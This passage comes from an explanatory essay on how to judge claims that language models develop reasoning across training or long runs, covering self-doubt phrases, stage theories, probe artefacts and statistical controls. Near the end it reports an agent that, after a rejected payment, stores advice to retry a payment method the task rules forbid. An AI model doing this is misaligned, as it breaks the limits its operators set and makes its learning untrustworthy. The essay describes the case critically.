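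The larger gain under uncertainty may be partly an artefact. The most uncertain fifth includes many first attempts that happened to go badly, so a second attempt would probably have done better on average even without the cue, and the study did not test this. The effect also varied by model, with Qwen2.5-7B gaining 6.0 points and Llama 3.1-8B losing 4.2.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, make a stronger case that expressing doubt helps. They cut off wrong solutions by two Qwen3 base models partway and had the models continue either directly or after a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", which gave no hint of where the error was. The direct continuations show how often a new attempt from the same point succeeds without such a phrase. The models recovered about 15% of failed solutions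 after a phrase of doubt. The advantage over direct continuation was greatest near the end of a solution, where direct continuations almost never recovered.

Their explanation is that many errors produce no visible contradiction, so a model that revises only when something looks wrong never returns to them. Reasoning models also recheck steps that look fine. In the study's traces, GPT-5 identified 622 to 755 successful self-corrections per reasoning model and only 10 to 44 per ordinary model. In the reasoning models, 22% to 35% of these corrections began without a visible error. Most checks of steps that looked fine were unnecessary, since on average only 24% of them concerned reasoning that was wrong. They can still be worthwhile if a needless check takes little compute.

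Removing expressions of doubt lowered accuracy. When the researchers blocked nine words, including "wait" and "maybe", the accuracy of two reasoning models fell by around 10%. They also trained each model on 800 of its own correct solutions, written under an instruction to express no doubt. The largest model's score on AIME fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, or from 24 problems to 13 on a test of only 30. The researchers did not compare this with training on 800 ordinary solutions, so some of the drop may come from the extra training itself.

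Kim and colleagues also offer a proof that occasional doubt is enough to reach the right answer. Let $H_0$ be the model's initial uncertainty about the answer, $\rho$ the chance that any given token expresses doubt, and $\delta$ the least amount by which each such token reduces uncertainty. The expected number of tokens needed to bring uncertainty down to a level $\eta$ is then at most

$$\frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

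If uncertainty starts at 2 bits and has to fall to 0.5, each token has a 1% chance of expressing doubt, and each expression of doubt removes 0.1 bits, the limit is 1,500 tokens. But the proof assumes that every expression of doubt reduces uncertainty, which is the point in dispute, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

Doubt can also lead a model to abandon a correct solution. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, calls this an "oops moment". In one of its examples, a model reached the correct answer of 11, re-examined the problem and finished with 17. The team's examples don't show how common this is. *FoE* (2026) found that reflection works much better early in a trace. During a model's first solution to a problem, 67.1% of its reflections on errors truly corrected them. During later solutions in the same trace, 64.2% were fake corrections and 31.1%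 were refusals to correct, so fewer than 5% worked.

These results are consistent with each other if spontaneous doubt is often a sign of trouble and checking sometimes fixes it. Checking is useful, but psychologists usually use "insight" to mean a sudden restructuring of the problem. The classic example is Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees, which stacked boxes to reach bananas. A phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" contains no new way of seeing a problem, and a model can recover after it just by redoing a sum.

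### Reading stages from the length of traces

Checkpoints are necessary to support a claim that a model passed through stages, but they aren't sufficient. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on code, mathematics and common-sense questions in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*. Traces grew longer as accuracy improved, then became shorter while accuracy held steady. By the end, the models did about as well with reasoning turned off.

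The researchers match this pattern to the "four stages of competence", a popular account of how people learn skills. In that account, a learner is first bad at a task without knowing it, then knowingly bad, then good with conscious effort, and finally good without effort. The researchers propose using trace length to identify which stage a model has reached.

The first two stages differ in whether the learner knows about the failure, which the study did not measure. Researchers could have asked the models for their confidence at each checkpoint and compared it with their accuracy. The study also found that the traces were less often correct and complete as the answers improved, which fits badly with a third stage that should involve effective reasoning.

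Shorter traces could also mean that the model was becoming narrowly fitted to its training questions, which would produce short traces, good scores on familiar tasks and worse scores elsewhere. Accuracy on the other two kinds of task did fall quickly as the traces shrank. The timing of the stages is also uncertain, because the paper describes training for 100 iterations and analysing the model every 50. If both figures use the same unit, there are only three points from which to identify four stages. Singh and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that their use of the stages is "interpretive rather than diagnostic".

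R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout its training, and both their length and their accuracy jumped at step 8,200. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the jump occurred because the developers had just raised the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Someone who saw only the graph could mistake the jump for the start of a new stage.

### What a learning curve can hide

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell what a model was learning, even with complete records of its training. Lam-Muir trained a 30-million-parameter model on an invented world of entities and relations. Each question names an entity and a chain of relations, and the answer is whatever lies at the end of the chain. The model moved on to longer chains once it answered more than 95% of new questions correctly. One version saw the questions in abstract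 symbols and another in English-like sentences.

The symbolic version needed 70 epochs (a unit of training time) to master chains of three relations. The verbal version needed 13,055, then mastered chains of four in eight more. We can't tell from the model's behaviour whether it spent those 13,055 epochs preparing for a breakthrough. It may have been developing mechanisms that it later reused, but throughout that time it never answered more than three of 40 four-relation questions correctly, and at the end it answered none correctly. Each version was trained only once, so chance may also have contributed to the difference between them.

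Automatic criteria can also give a false account of how a model learned. Lam-Muir preregistered a classifier to label the shape of each learning curve. It labelled the curve for four-relation questions a "distributed climb", although the curve was flat apart from occasional brief rises. With 1,643 measurements, a few lucky scores were enough to make the curve fail the classifier's test for flatness.

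He also trained probes to detect the coming answer in the model's hidden state before the model could produce it. They succeeded slightly, with 5.6% accuracy on the verbal version compared with 4.8% for a baseline that used only how common each answer was. The natural next step was to repeat the measurement at many checkpoints, but changes across checkpoints were impossible to interpret. Only questions that the model still got wrong were eligible, so questions left the group because the model had learned them.

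In a hypothetical example, a probe is right about 60% of the time on five easy questions and 20% on five hard ones, for an average of 40%. The model then learns to answer the easy questions, so they drop out of the average, and the probe's accuracy on the hard ones rises to 30%. The measured average falls from 40% to 30%, even though the probe has improved on the remaining questions. Lam-Muir found no fixed group of questions that stayed eligible for even two consecutive checkpoints and still covered all the possible answers, so he reported no curve.

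### Checkpoint studies with better controls

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) used the developmental method more carefully. The researchers studied whether models track what characters in a story believe. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage and leaves, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to "garage" and "fridge". In other versions, David watches Marta move the wine, or the last sentence describes him going to fetch it.

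They used the same 192 passages at every checkpoint, so changes in the mix of questions could not create a trend, and they read the probabilities directly, which removed the randomness of sampling. They also compared two families of models, Pythia and Olmo2, at several sizes. The Pythia models, which had seen far less text, stayed at chance at every size tested, while the two larger Olmo2 models improved late in training.

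The researchers also tested whether models could identify where the wine was at the start and end of the story, a simpler ability that tracking beliefs should require. The largest Olmo2 model generally learned this before it learned to track beliefs. We would expect that order if the simpler ability supports belief tracking, but the model may have learned it first just because the questions are easier.

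More demanding tests by Rivière and colleagues showed that part of the improvement was a response to words such as "thinks". The two larger Olmo2 models beat chance on David's false belief only when the sentence contained such a word. "Thinks" also pushed the largest model towards the wine's original location when David had watched the move. The same model even favoured the garage when the question was what Marta thought, although she had moved the wine herself. Late in training, its accuracy suddenly dropped on the passages where David had seen everything and the sentence said "thinks". A study that tested only false beliefs could have reported the improvement as a new stage of understanding other minds.

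Some claims about phases of training are well supported. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes work by Tyler Chang and colleagues, who compared small language models with n-gram models, which predict a word only from the few words before it. During training, the language models' predictions most resembled those based on single-word frequencies at first, then those based on pairs of words, then on sequences of three, four and then five. Other researchers have since found this progression in models of different sizes trained on different text. The sequence is convincing because each phase is defined numerically and the order repeats. It also doesn't assume that the model is conscious of anything.

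Interventions can add evidence about what caused a change. Trott and Rivière found parts of a model that began attending to helpful context words when the model began to separate the meanings of ambiguous words such as "lamb". Disabling those parts worsened performance, except at early checkpoints, before the model had learned the task.

### How chance produces a growth story

A growth story about a long run can appear when nothing has changed at all. Suppose an agent works through six similar episodes, and its trace has a constant 30% chance of mentioning marginal cost in each. An analyst looks for runs in which the agent never mentions it in the first three episodes and mentions it at least twice in the last three. The chance of this in any one run is

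$$0.7^3 \times \left(3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3\right) = 0.343 \times 0.216 \approx 0.074$$

That is only 7.4%, so a single such run looks meaningful. But if the analyst has 20 runs to look through, the chance that at least one fits is

$$1 - (1 - 0.074)^{20} \approx 0.79$$

An analyst who publishes only that run will seem to have recorded the moment when the agent grasped an economic idea. If the analyst would also accept the reverse pattern, as a sign that the agent had absorbed the idea and no longer needed to write it down, the chance of finding either pattern rises to 96%.

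One short run can establish little, as shuffling the episode labels shows. Suppose the agent mentions marginal cost only in the last three of the six episodes. There are 20 ways to place three mentions among six episodes, so this order would arise by chance 5% of the time. With only two mentions, both would fall in the last three episodes by chance 20% of the time.

It is better to use all the runs. With 20 runs, the analyst can compare 60 early episodes with 60 late ones. If the episodes are independent and the true rate stays at 30%, the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points. A rise from 30% to 60% would be easy to distinguish from chance variation.

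Five controls rule out most of the false stories:

- **Repeated samples.** Run the same prompt or sequence many times and report how often the pattern occurs, including the runs that don't fit.
- **Fixed questions.** Use the same questions early and late, so that a change in the tasks doesn't look like a change in the model.
- **A base-model comparison.** For a claim about training, test the model from before that training. For a long run, test the same model with none of the accumulated text.
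- **Shuffled episode order.** Give the agent the same episodes in different orders. If it mentions cost whenever a certain episode comes up, the cause is that episode and not experience.
- **Criteria set in advance.** Decide what would count as growth before reading the traces, then check it on new runs.

### Model diaries

*Machine Ethology*, a blog about the behaviour of AI models, applied some of these controls in its series *Reading the Grain*, in which four versions of Claude Opus wrote diaries with no assigned task. Each model wrote 15 notebooks of 20 entries and received all its earlier entries before writing a new one. The later entries sound more settled. One reads "I just want to be here", and phrases that distance the writer from its own statements became 20% to 57% less common, depending on the model.

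The repeated notebooks show that this drift was not a chance result of one run. Before generating the last five notebooks for each model, the author wrote down which earlier findings should recur. Most did, but the author withdrew a ranking of the models by the range of subjects they covered, because it depended on the method of analysis.

Differences in length caused a larger error. Opus 4.6 at first seemed to lead in 13 of 15 topics, but its entries averaged 2,000 words, while those of Opus 4.5 averaged only 360. If every 100 words had a 5% chance of touching on a topic, a 360-word entry would touch on it 17% of the time and a 2,000-word entry 64% of the time. After a strict correction for length, Opus 4.6 led in only five topics. The same correction is needed when an agent's traces get longer during a run, because the agent will mention marginal cost more often even if its focus on cost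 hasn't changed.

The diaries still don't show that a model matured. The same fixed weights produced entries 1 and 20, but the model had the 19 earlier entries in its context when it wrote the last one. Some of the change is almost automatic, since a first entry has no earlier entries to refer to. A model trained on human diaries may also write a calm, reflective entry simply because long diaries tend to continue that way.

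A researcher could test this by giving the model 19 entries from a different model's notebook, or its own entries in shuffled order, and asking for the twentieth. If the new entry sounds just as settled, the tone comes from continuing a long diary rather than from anything the model worked out along the way. *Reading the Grain* rightly distinguishes what a model writes from what it might experience.

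### Long business simulations

Business simulations need the same care and add other difficulties. In STOCKTAKE, where agents ordered stock for 26 weeks, prices and disruptions changed weekly. An agent might write more about cost in week 20 than in week 5 simply because freight had become expensive. Researchers can't shuffle the weeks, because each week's stock depends on earlier orders. But they can run many simulations with the same disruptions at different times, and check whether the agent handles a port closure better late in a run than early.

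Restarting the agent halfway through would test more directly whether it had learned from experience. At week 14, one copy of the agent would continue with its full history. Another would receive the same stock, outstanding orders and market data, but none of the earlier decisions or written reasons. If both copies then earn the same on average over many runs, the agent's experience has not improved its decisions, even if its later reasons sound wiser. If the copy with the full history earns more, a third copy given that history without the written reasons would show whether the reasons helped.

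Simulations in which a business can fail have the same shifting-population problem that Lam-Muir encountered. If half the agents go bankrupt by month six, the traces from month twelve come only from the survivors. Their reasoning may look better on average than the reasoning in month one even if no agent improved, so researchers have to follow the same agents from start to finish.

Written lessons can also preserve mistakes. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent whose task rules forbid using travel certificates to pay for changes to a reservation. After the system rejects such a payment, the agent may decide that it took the steps in the wrong order and store advice to reorder them and try again. This advice repeats the forbidden payment, even though it looks like learning from experience. An analyst has to check whether the agent does better on new tasks with the note than without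 it.
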